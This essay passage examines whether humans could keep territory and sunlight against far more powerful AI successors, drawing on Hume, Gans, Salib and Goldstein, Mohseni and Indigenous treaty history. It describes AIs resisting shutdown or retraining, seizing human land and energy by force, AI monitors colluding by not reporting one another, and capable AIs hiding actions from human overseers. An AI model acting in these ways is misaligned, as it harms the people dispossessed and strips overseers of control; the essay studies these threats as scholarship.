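Yudkowsky seems right that something won't necessarily happen just because it would require little sacrifice. But he is predicting what AIs that care nothing for humans would do, which doesn't count against the claim that AI successors would owe humans sunlight. The small sacrifice makes that duty easier to defend, because AI successors could hardly object that it was too demanding.

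Someone who simply adds up welfare could favour darkening the Earth, even though it receives only a trivial part of the Sun's output. If a digital mind ran on 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the Earth's sunlight could power 1.7 quadrillion of them, more than 200,000 for every living person.

AI successors that cared about keeping people alive might still take nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 billion watts would keep every human body running, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing the food under lamps might take a hundred times as much power, but that would still be only about 0.05% of the sunlight. AI successors could therefore keep eight billion people alive indoors and use the rest. This would respect a right not to be killed, but no one could farm or fish outdoors again, and the hogfish would die with its reef.

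*on eating the sun*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses taking the Sun apart for its matter and energy. One commenter replies that in any roughly democratic future, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. The sovereignty model would protect this wish better than a vote, because humans could object to any use of the Sun that ruined life on Earth, even if digital voters outnumbered them. They couldn't claim to own the Sun, since nobody lives there.

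### Unoccupied space

No humans live on Mercury, so there is no community there whose way of life needs protecting. Under the sovereignty model, humans would therefore have no more claim to the planet than AI successors would. Either could visit or settle it, though AI successors would probably get there first.

The sovereignty model would allow territorial claims in space that international law forbids. If people settled on Mars and raised children there, their way of life would come to depend on the place, and they would gain a claim to the land and ice they relied on. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, space and everything in it is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", or by use or occupation, although a state would keep jurisdiction over the people and equipment it had sent.

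The treaty would help humans if it bound AI successors, because the successors could not then claim Mercury by covering it with machines. But its parties are states, which are also responsible for what their companies do in space. AI successors that belonged to no state could say they had never agreed to it.

The model would limit what AI successors could do even in empty places, because the effects could spill over into inhabited ones. Dismantling the Moon would displace nobody, but it would weaken the tides, and many corals time their spawning by moonlight. Reef fish such as the hogfish would therefore have grounds for complaint.

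The sovereignty model is the wrong argument for humans who want a share of space. It strongly protects the place where people live, but it doesn't give them a right to a fair share of everything else. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give humans 0.01% of all resources, and 0.01% of the Sun's output alone is about 220,000 times as much energy as the Earth receives. A cosmopolitan could also argue that everyone has an equal claim to the planets, regardless of who arrives first.

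### AIs with nowhere to go

The model looks harshest to newcomers. Suppose a company creates ten million sentient digital minds and goes bankrupt, and the owner of its computers plans to switch them off. The minds have done nothing wrong and have no land. Would it be fair to tell them that every place they could run already belongs to someone else?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about countries that may disappear under the sea. Cara Nine bases her answer on Locke's condition that people who take land must leave enough for others. She also uses Robert Nozick's example of a desert where every waterhole but one dries up. Nozick thinks the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes for the water, because other people's need limits his property rights. Likewise, a people that loses its islands could have a claim on the land that remains.

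In *Floating Provisos and Sinking Islands*, Kolers accepts Nine's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. He distinguishes land from territory, which he defines as "the ratio of justice to land use". On this unusual definition, territory can grow if people share land more justly, even though the amount of land is fixed or shrinking. One people can therefore gain territory without another losing it. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the same paper for the idea of "interstitial" states, presumably states that fit into the gaps between or inside others.

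Kolers was writing about islanders, but his idea might suit digital minds better. They need computers, electricity and protection from deletion, which take up much less room than farms. Vatican City governs itself on less than half a square kilometre in the middle of Rome and gets its water from Italy. A community of digital minds could perhaps govern its own data centre in Canada in much the same way, with a guaranteed power supply and without anyone having to leave the river valley.

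If a people can remain sovereign without land, digital minds spread over rented computers in several countries could perhaps be sovereign without it too. *Promoting the Continued Sovereign Status of Deterritorialized Island Nations* argues that other countries should go on recognising island states after the sea has covered them. Australia has already promised this to Tuvalu in a treaty signed in 2023.

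Unlike islanders, who lose a particular home mostly because of other people's emissions, the digital minds never had a home. They need somewhere to run but have no claim to get a particular place back. Still, somebody is responsible for them, just as somebody is responsible for the rising sea. If a human company made them, its country ought to make sure that they can go on running. Making them members of its society, as Donaldson and Kymlicka propose for domesticated animals, might do this better than giving them territory.

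Even nationalists, who think a nation may put its own members first, may have to accept such duties. Angell (2017), in *New territorial rights for sinking island states*, argues that nationalists' own moral commitments give them duties to climate refugees, contrary to the usual assumption that they owe refugees little. A nation that highly values its own self-government can't easily treat other peoples' self-government as worthless. The same reasoning could apply to a community of digital minds that wanted to govern itself.

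AI successors that copied themselves until they ran out of power would have a much weaker claim. If they filled all their computers with new minds and then asked for the river valley, they would breach Rawls's principle against using up one's own resources and then claiming a neighbour's. The new minds' gain from the valley would not matter, however large, if the AIs had created the need themselves.

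The new copies would still be innocent, since none of them chose to be made, and it would be wrong to let them die to punish whoever made them. But the society that made them should be the first to provide for them. It could slow down its other minds to free some power, or build more collectors in space, where nearly all the Sun's light goes unused.

Moving the copies to the Moon would slow their conversations with minds on Earth. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to get there, which a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human would experience as more than twenty minutes. Talking to Earth would become something like exchanging letters. This would be a real loss, but a smaller one than the residents would suffer if they had to leave the valley.

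In the early years, when nearly all computers were on Earth and AIs had built nothing in space, there might be no spare power to give. In that case, humans might owe innocent new AIs temporary use of human power grids, even if sharing them was a burden, as countries owe refugees shelter after a war they did not start.

Rawls's principle would bind humans as well. Suppose AI successors had settled Mercury and built a way of life there, and humans had ruined their own farmland through careless use. Humans could ask the AIs for help, but they could not demand Mercury. If the farmland had failed because the AIs' collectors had dimmed the sunlight, the AIs would have to restore the light and compensate humans for the lost harvests.

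## Whether territorial recognition can bind a much stronger party

Whether humans have a valid claim to their territory is separate from whether a much stronger party would honour it. AIs that had dimmed the Sun might owe humans light and compensation, but they might refuse to provide either. The Piankeshaw may have had a good claim to their land, but the U.S. Supreme Court would not act on it. Conversely, governments today respect many borders that began with a conquest.

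Some philosophers think the two questions are connected, because a claim that the stronger party can ignore without consequence is not really a right.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of this view in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel its resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures could own nothing against human wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

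Hume thought people have rules of justice because the rules are useful to parties who can hurt each other. Two farmers of similar strength both gain by respecting each other's fences, since otherwise each would have to guard his crops all night. Neither gains anything similar by respecting a mouse's nest. Hume said humans are in this position towards animals. AI successors might be in the same position towards humans.

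Hume's theory makes rights depend on weapons. A village would lose the right to its fields once its neighbour bought bombers it couldn't defend against. Hume himself wrote that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" such a gap in power, and led Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice and even humanity. He seems to have thought the Europeans were wrong. But on his theory their mistake was apparently to underestimate how well Native Americans could fight back, and that is not the main thing wrong with conquest.

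Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that people and animals need rights because stronger parties threaten their interests, so weakness is part of the reason for having a right. Even Bauböck, who thinks animals cannot be equal partners in making law, grants them a claim against interference.

Hume is more convincing about what happens in practice. If nobody can resist the stronger party, the weaker party keeps its land only as long as the stronger party allows it. A right still affects what the stronger party owes. A host who asks a guest to leave owes her nothing, but a landlord who throws out a tenant with a valid lease owes her the house back or damages. This helps the tenant only if the landlord cares what he owes or somebody else can make him honor it.

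### An AI that can take whatever it wants

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans examines the extreme case with a "jungle" model, in which power replaces voluntary exchange. Anyone can take everything from a weaker person at no cost, and the weak cannot band together. Gans adds an AI that is stronger than any human and can always use more resources, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. The only stable outcome in this model is that the AI takes everything.

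Suppose ten people each hold 10 units of land. The AI takes all 100. If it had no use for more than 40, at least 60 would remain, so the result depends on how much land the AI can use as well as on its strength. A border would make no difference, because nobody in the model enforces borders.

Gans then assumes that gaining power uses up resources. Suppose the AI starts out weak and has to spend 2 units on becoming strong enough to rob each of the first eight people, but 12 units for each of the last two. It would rob eight people and stop, because gaining the power to rob either of the last two would take more resources than the robbery would yield. A weaker party can therefore survive without being able to win, if robbing it would use more resources than it would bring in.

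Gans's main conclusion, which is more optimistic, is that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI could not make humans worse off. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist whose goal is power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with its creation that humans have with theirs. Suppose it has earned 5 units of land through trade. If it builds a power-seeking AI to seize the other 100, the new AI will take those and the 5 as well. The paperclip AI would foresee this and keep trading.

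Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal. The argument also relies on the paperclip AI choosing not to build a power-seeking AI, so it doesn't cover humans who build one themselves, such as an army that tells an AI to seize its neighbour's territory.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AIs that are strong enough to threaten humans but could still lose a war. They begin with current law, which treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. The company will want to shut down or retrain an AI that has the wrong goals, and the AI will want to prevent that.

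They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In their example, each side gets 3,000 units of value if both hold back. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Either side, AI or human, therefore gains 2,000 by attacking if it expects the other to hold back, and 1,000 if it expects the other to attack.

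Salib and Goldstein propose that humans let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their article is about the rights humans should give AIs, so applying it to human territory extends their argument, but it contains a serious objection to relying on a border treaty. They argue that humans and AIs could not credibly agree never to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no working court in which to sue. A treaty recognising all human territory would have the same weakness.

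Ordinary trades are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time, and if either side cheated, the other could sue. In the example, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have got by attacking. Both sides are then better off keeping the peace, as long as each trusts the other not to attack first.

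The prospect of future trade deters an attack only if the AI is patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if an AI valued each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series starting at 3 units would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 units to it, and it would gain more by attacking.

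Humans would also need something to sell. Comparative advantage could give them work even if AIs were better at everything, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this depends on what AIs are short of. AIs short of computer chips might pay people to maintain their machines, since people don't run on chips. But if AIs were short of energy, they would have a reason to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Trade is therefore least reliable when AIs are short of what human territory provides, such as sunlight or water. The people of the river valley could also lose their land without any breach of contract if they gradually sold it to AI buyers.

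War destroys resources, which gives even a stronger party some reason to compromise. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. The same calculation works for unequal parties. If AI successors were 99% certain to win a war that destroyed only 1% of resources, they could expect 98.01% from fighting. They would gain from peace only if humans kept less than 1.99%, and humans now hold nearly everything.

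Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument doesn't work for an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trading with them. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, since it would need to win before humans could destroy the things it wanted.

### How much leverage humans would need

A peaceful bargain could still leave humans much worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, explains that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if negotiations failed. If AI successors could take most of a valley if talks broke down, its human residents might sensibly agree to give up half of it.

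Mohseni's model has one pool of resources for humans and AIs to divide. Humans need a certain share to be as well off as they were before AI. In a worked example this share is one-third, because AI has made resources three times as productive in human hands. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them this much only if they have enough leverage, which can come from two places:

- **Dependence:** the part of its output that the AI would lose without human work, institutions and infrastructure.
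- **Damage:** the loss that humans could impose on the AI if talks failed, as a share of the most it could produce.

Humans can stay above their old standard of living only if these two add up to more than the share they need. The following cases use the one-third share with invented amounts of leverage:

| Dependence | Damage | Total leverage | Could humans keep one-third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
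| 10% | 0% | 10% | No |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | No |
| 0% | 40% | 40% | Yes |

A "yes" means only that some division would suit both sides. A tough negotiator could still push humans' share below one-third. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions, assuming an AI that does not care about humans. A bargain that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of the combinations, but the parties reached one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

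Courts, treaties and alliances can protect humans in this model by penalizing an AI that breaks the rules, but the penalty has to grow with the AI's capacity. If humans can destroy 40 units of output and the AI can produce 100, the AI would lose 40% of its output and the border may hold. If the AI's capacity grows to 1,000 units, it would lose only 4%.

The share that humans need could fall too. If AI successors used the whole Sun, the Earth's light would be less than a billionth of their energy supply, and a tiny threat might be enough to protect it. Mohseni agrees that growth could reduce human needs to a tiny share of an AI's resources, but replies, much as Yudkowsky did about sunlight, that this alone gives an AI no reason to spare them. Under the model, the most dangerous time could also come early, when AIs no longer needed human workers but had not yet spread into space, because human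 land and energy would then be a large share of what the AIs could use.

Leverage would also protect some territories much better than others. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several competing groups, they will underbid one another until none of them gains. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere has bargaining power. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might be able to bargain for its territory for years after Bangladesh could no longer do so. The Sentinelese have nothing to withhold, even though all three have a valid claim under the sovereignty model.

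Humans would need no leverage over an AI that cared enough about them, but how much care is enough depends on the AI's other goals. If those goals are insatiable, Mohseni finds that the care required approaches complete alignment with human interests as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AIs will need humans less as they improve. Mohseni also accepts that humans could keep what they have if AIs could get everything they wanted elsewhere.

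### Promises that outlast the balance of power

In the Two Row Wampum, Dutch settlers and the Haudenosaunee agreed not to interfere in each other's affairs, but the stronger party broke the promise once it no longer needed the weaker one. Some historians doubt that the treaty dates from 1613, but Donaldson and Kymlicka say that the Haudenosaunee later renewed it with the English and the French. No court could enforce it, but the Dutch wanted furs and the British wanted Haudenosaunee help against France, so both had reasons to keep their word.

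The balance of power changed after Britain took Canada from France in 1763 and the United States became independent twenty years later. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that settler states later violated the treaty through land theft, forced assimilation and cultural genocide. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga leader, travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear his people's case against Canada. Several small countries were sympathetic, but Britain helped block the case. In 1924 the Canadian government replaced the traditional council at Grand River, in Ontario, with an elected one under Canadian law.

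In the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua with the Haudenosaunee, the United States recognised the land of the Seneca, one of their nations. In the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam anyway, which flooded about a third of a Seneca reservation and forced hundreds of people to move.

This is close to what Mohseni calls a problem of commitment, in which a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Mohseni therefore recommends that humans bind AIs to future terms while humans can still stop them from becoming more powerful. The Haudenosaunee got their promise early, while they were strong, but it failed because nobody could enforce it once they were weak.

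Later Canadian treaties have fared better. Starting in 1993, eleven of the fourteen First Nations in the Yukon signed agreements that gave them ownership of nearly 9% of the territory, powers of self-government, and a role in planning the use of other land. The Yukon government tested that role in 2014. A planning commission had proposed protecting 80% of the Peel River watershed, but the government adopted its own plan, which opened about 70% to mining. First Nations sued, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada threw out the government's plan. The plan the parties signed in 2019 protects about 83% of the watershed.

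Canadian judges therefore enforced the promise against a Canadian government. They could do this partly because courts recognised the First Nations' treaty and because the government obeyed the ruling. A ruling in 1924 would have had little effect if the government had been willing to ignore it.

Recognition can also change the people who receive it. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, who has worked with First Nations people in the Yukon, argued in 2016 that northern Indigenous people might not want to live in *Zoopolis*. He thinks the ideas of sovereignty and citizenship carry assumptions from the history of European states. Many northern hunters see animals as persons with whom they have relations of respect and exchange, and believe that an animal may give itself to a hunter who behaves properly. Donaldson and Kymlicka would instead treat moose as members of a foreign nation and end the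 hunting of them.

To get self-government agreements, First Nations had to adopt constitutions, citizenship rules and boundaries in a form that Canadian officials could recognise. AI successors might similarly deal only with human communities that organised themselves in ways the AIs found convenient, for example by authorising one representative to answer any question within a second. A town that did this might keep its land but lose the slow public meetings in which its people had always made decisions.

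Te Urewera is a large forest in New Zealand and the homeland of the Tūhoe people, whose land the Crown confiscated or acquired unfairly in the nineteenth century. In 2010 the government refused to return the forest to Tūhoe ownership. As a compromise, the Te Urewera Act 2014 ended the forest's status as a national park and made it a legal person that owns itself. A board speaks for the forest, and since 2017 Tūhoe have chosen six of the nine members.

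New Zealand's courts enforce the arrangement, and the government has largely kept to it. In 2023 a Tūhoe man brought a case over the removal of old huts from the forest, and a High Court judge ruled that the removal had been unlawful. So an outside court can still overrule the people who speak for Te Urewera. Parliament could also repeal the Te Urewera Act by an ordinary majority. Tūhoe have much more authority than they had when the land was a national park, but they depend on New Zealand voters continuing to see the arrangement as fair.

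### Peoples who made no treaty

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in the Ecuadorian Amazon and avoid contact with outsiders. They have never negotiated with Ecuador, but in 1999 the government set aside a zone for them and banned oil drilling and logging there. The 2008 constitution forbids extraction on the territory of peoples in voluntary isolation. These rules did not keep outsiders away, and attackers killed members of the two peoples in 2003, 2006 and 2013.

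Human rights advocates took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have accepted its authority. In 2024, in its first judgment about peoples in voluntary isolation, the court held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect them. It also told Ecuador to carry out the result of a 2023 referendum, in which about 59% of voters chose to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground.

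The court has no police, so Ecuador has to enforce the judgment against itself. Ecuador's own Constitutional Court had given the government a year to stop the drilling, but the government missed the August 2024 deadline and asked for several more years. Oil production continued even though international judges and most Ecuadorian voters sided with the isolated peoples.

India has protected the Sentinelese more effectively, although no foreign court has ordered it to. A 1956 regulation protects the tribes of the Andaman Islands, and India forbids boats to come within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel. Government expeditions used to leave coconuts and other gifts on the beach, but India stopped them in the 1990s. India did not punish the islanders who killed two fishermen in 2006 and the American missionary John Allen Chau in 2018. After Chau's death, the police arrested people who had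 helped him reach the island, and in 2025 they arrested another American who had landed there.

The Sentinelese could resist India's navy only with bows and arrows, so they are about as close as any human community comes to Hume's powerless creatures. India's policy of restraint has protected them for decades. The officials who adopted it knew that contact had brought epidemics to the neighbouring Great Andamanese, whose population fell from several thousand to a few dozen.

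But India gives up very little by leaving the Sentinelese alone. The Jarawa, another people of the Andamans, live under the same regulation, and a main road runs through their reserve. India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to close that stretch in 2002, but they kept it open for years because other islanders used it. India might have been less careful with North Sentinel if it had lain between two large towns.

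### Whether AI societies would contain a protector

These cases contradict the jungle model, because weaker parties sometimes kept land that stronger ones could easily have taken. Where the promises held, either judges were willing to rule for the weaker party and governments were willing to obey, or officials and voters in the stronger society thought that taking the land would be wrong. The Haudenosaunee failed in 1923 because they had too little of either kind of support. But a handful of cases can't show how often protection works, and in all of these the protectors were human and could imagine losing their own homes.

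If groups of AIs had different goals, one could act as a third party and defend a human border to stop a rival from expanding, as in the protectorates discussed earlier. But Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI, with the same goals, could act as a single decision-maker. In that case, humans would have no rival to appeal to. Mohseni points out that even if a separate AI enforced the border, humans would depend on how much it cared about them.

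AI societies might also contain AIs that think humans should keep their land. In Mohseni's model, these AIs could lose influence even if they started out in the majority. Suppose that most AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans and a few leave nothing. The ones that leave nothing have more to spend on making copies, so they spread unless somebody punishes them. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%. That is more than the 10% they save, so the AIs that leave nothing die out.

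The outcome changes if the monitors come from the population they monitor, because AIs that take human land will not report each other. With these numbers, the system works while fewer than a third of the AIs are takers. Above a third, the average penalty falls below 10%, and the takers spread until they replace the others. Humans might see almost no change for years and then lose their protection quickly.

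In 1763 Britain forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly to avoid wars with Native Americans. British officials could do little to stop the many settlers who went anyway and gained land, while those who obeyed the ban got nothing for it.

Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch. Humans could monitor the AIs at first, but a much more capable AI might learn to hide its actions. A single group of kind AIs would probably not be enough either, since in the model, AIs that give resources to humans grow more slowly than AIs that don't.

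Humans have an important advantage over the Haudenosaunee, who could not choose what kind of people the Dutch and the English would be. Humans are building the AIs that might one day outmatch them, so they could try to make AIs that care whether a weaker community keeps its land, and could test them before giving them the power to take it. But Salib and Goldstein say that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI has the goals its makers want.
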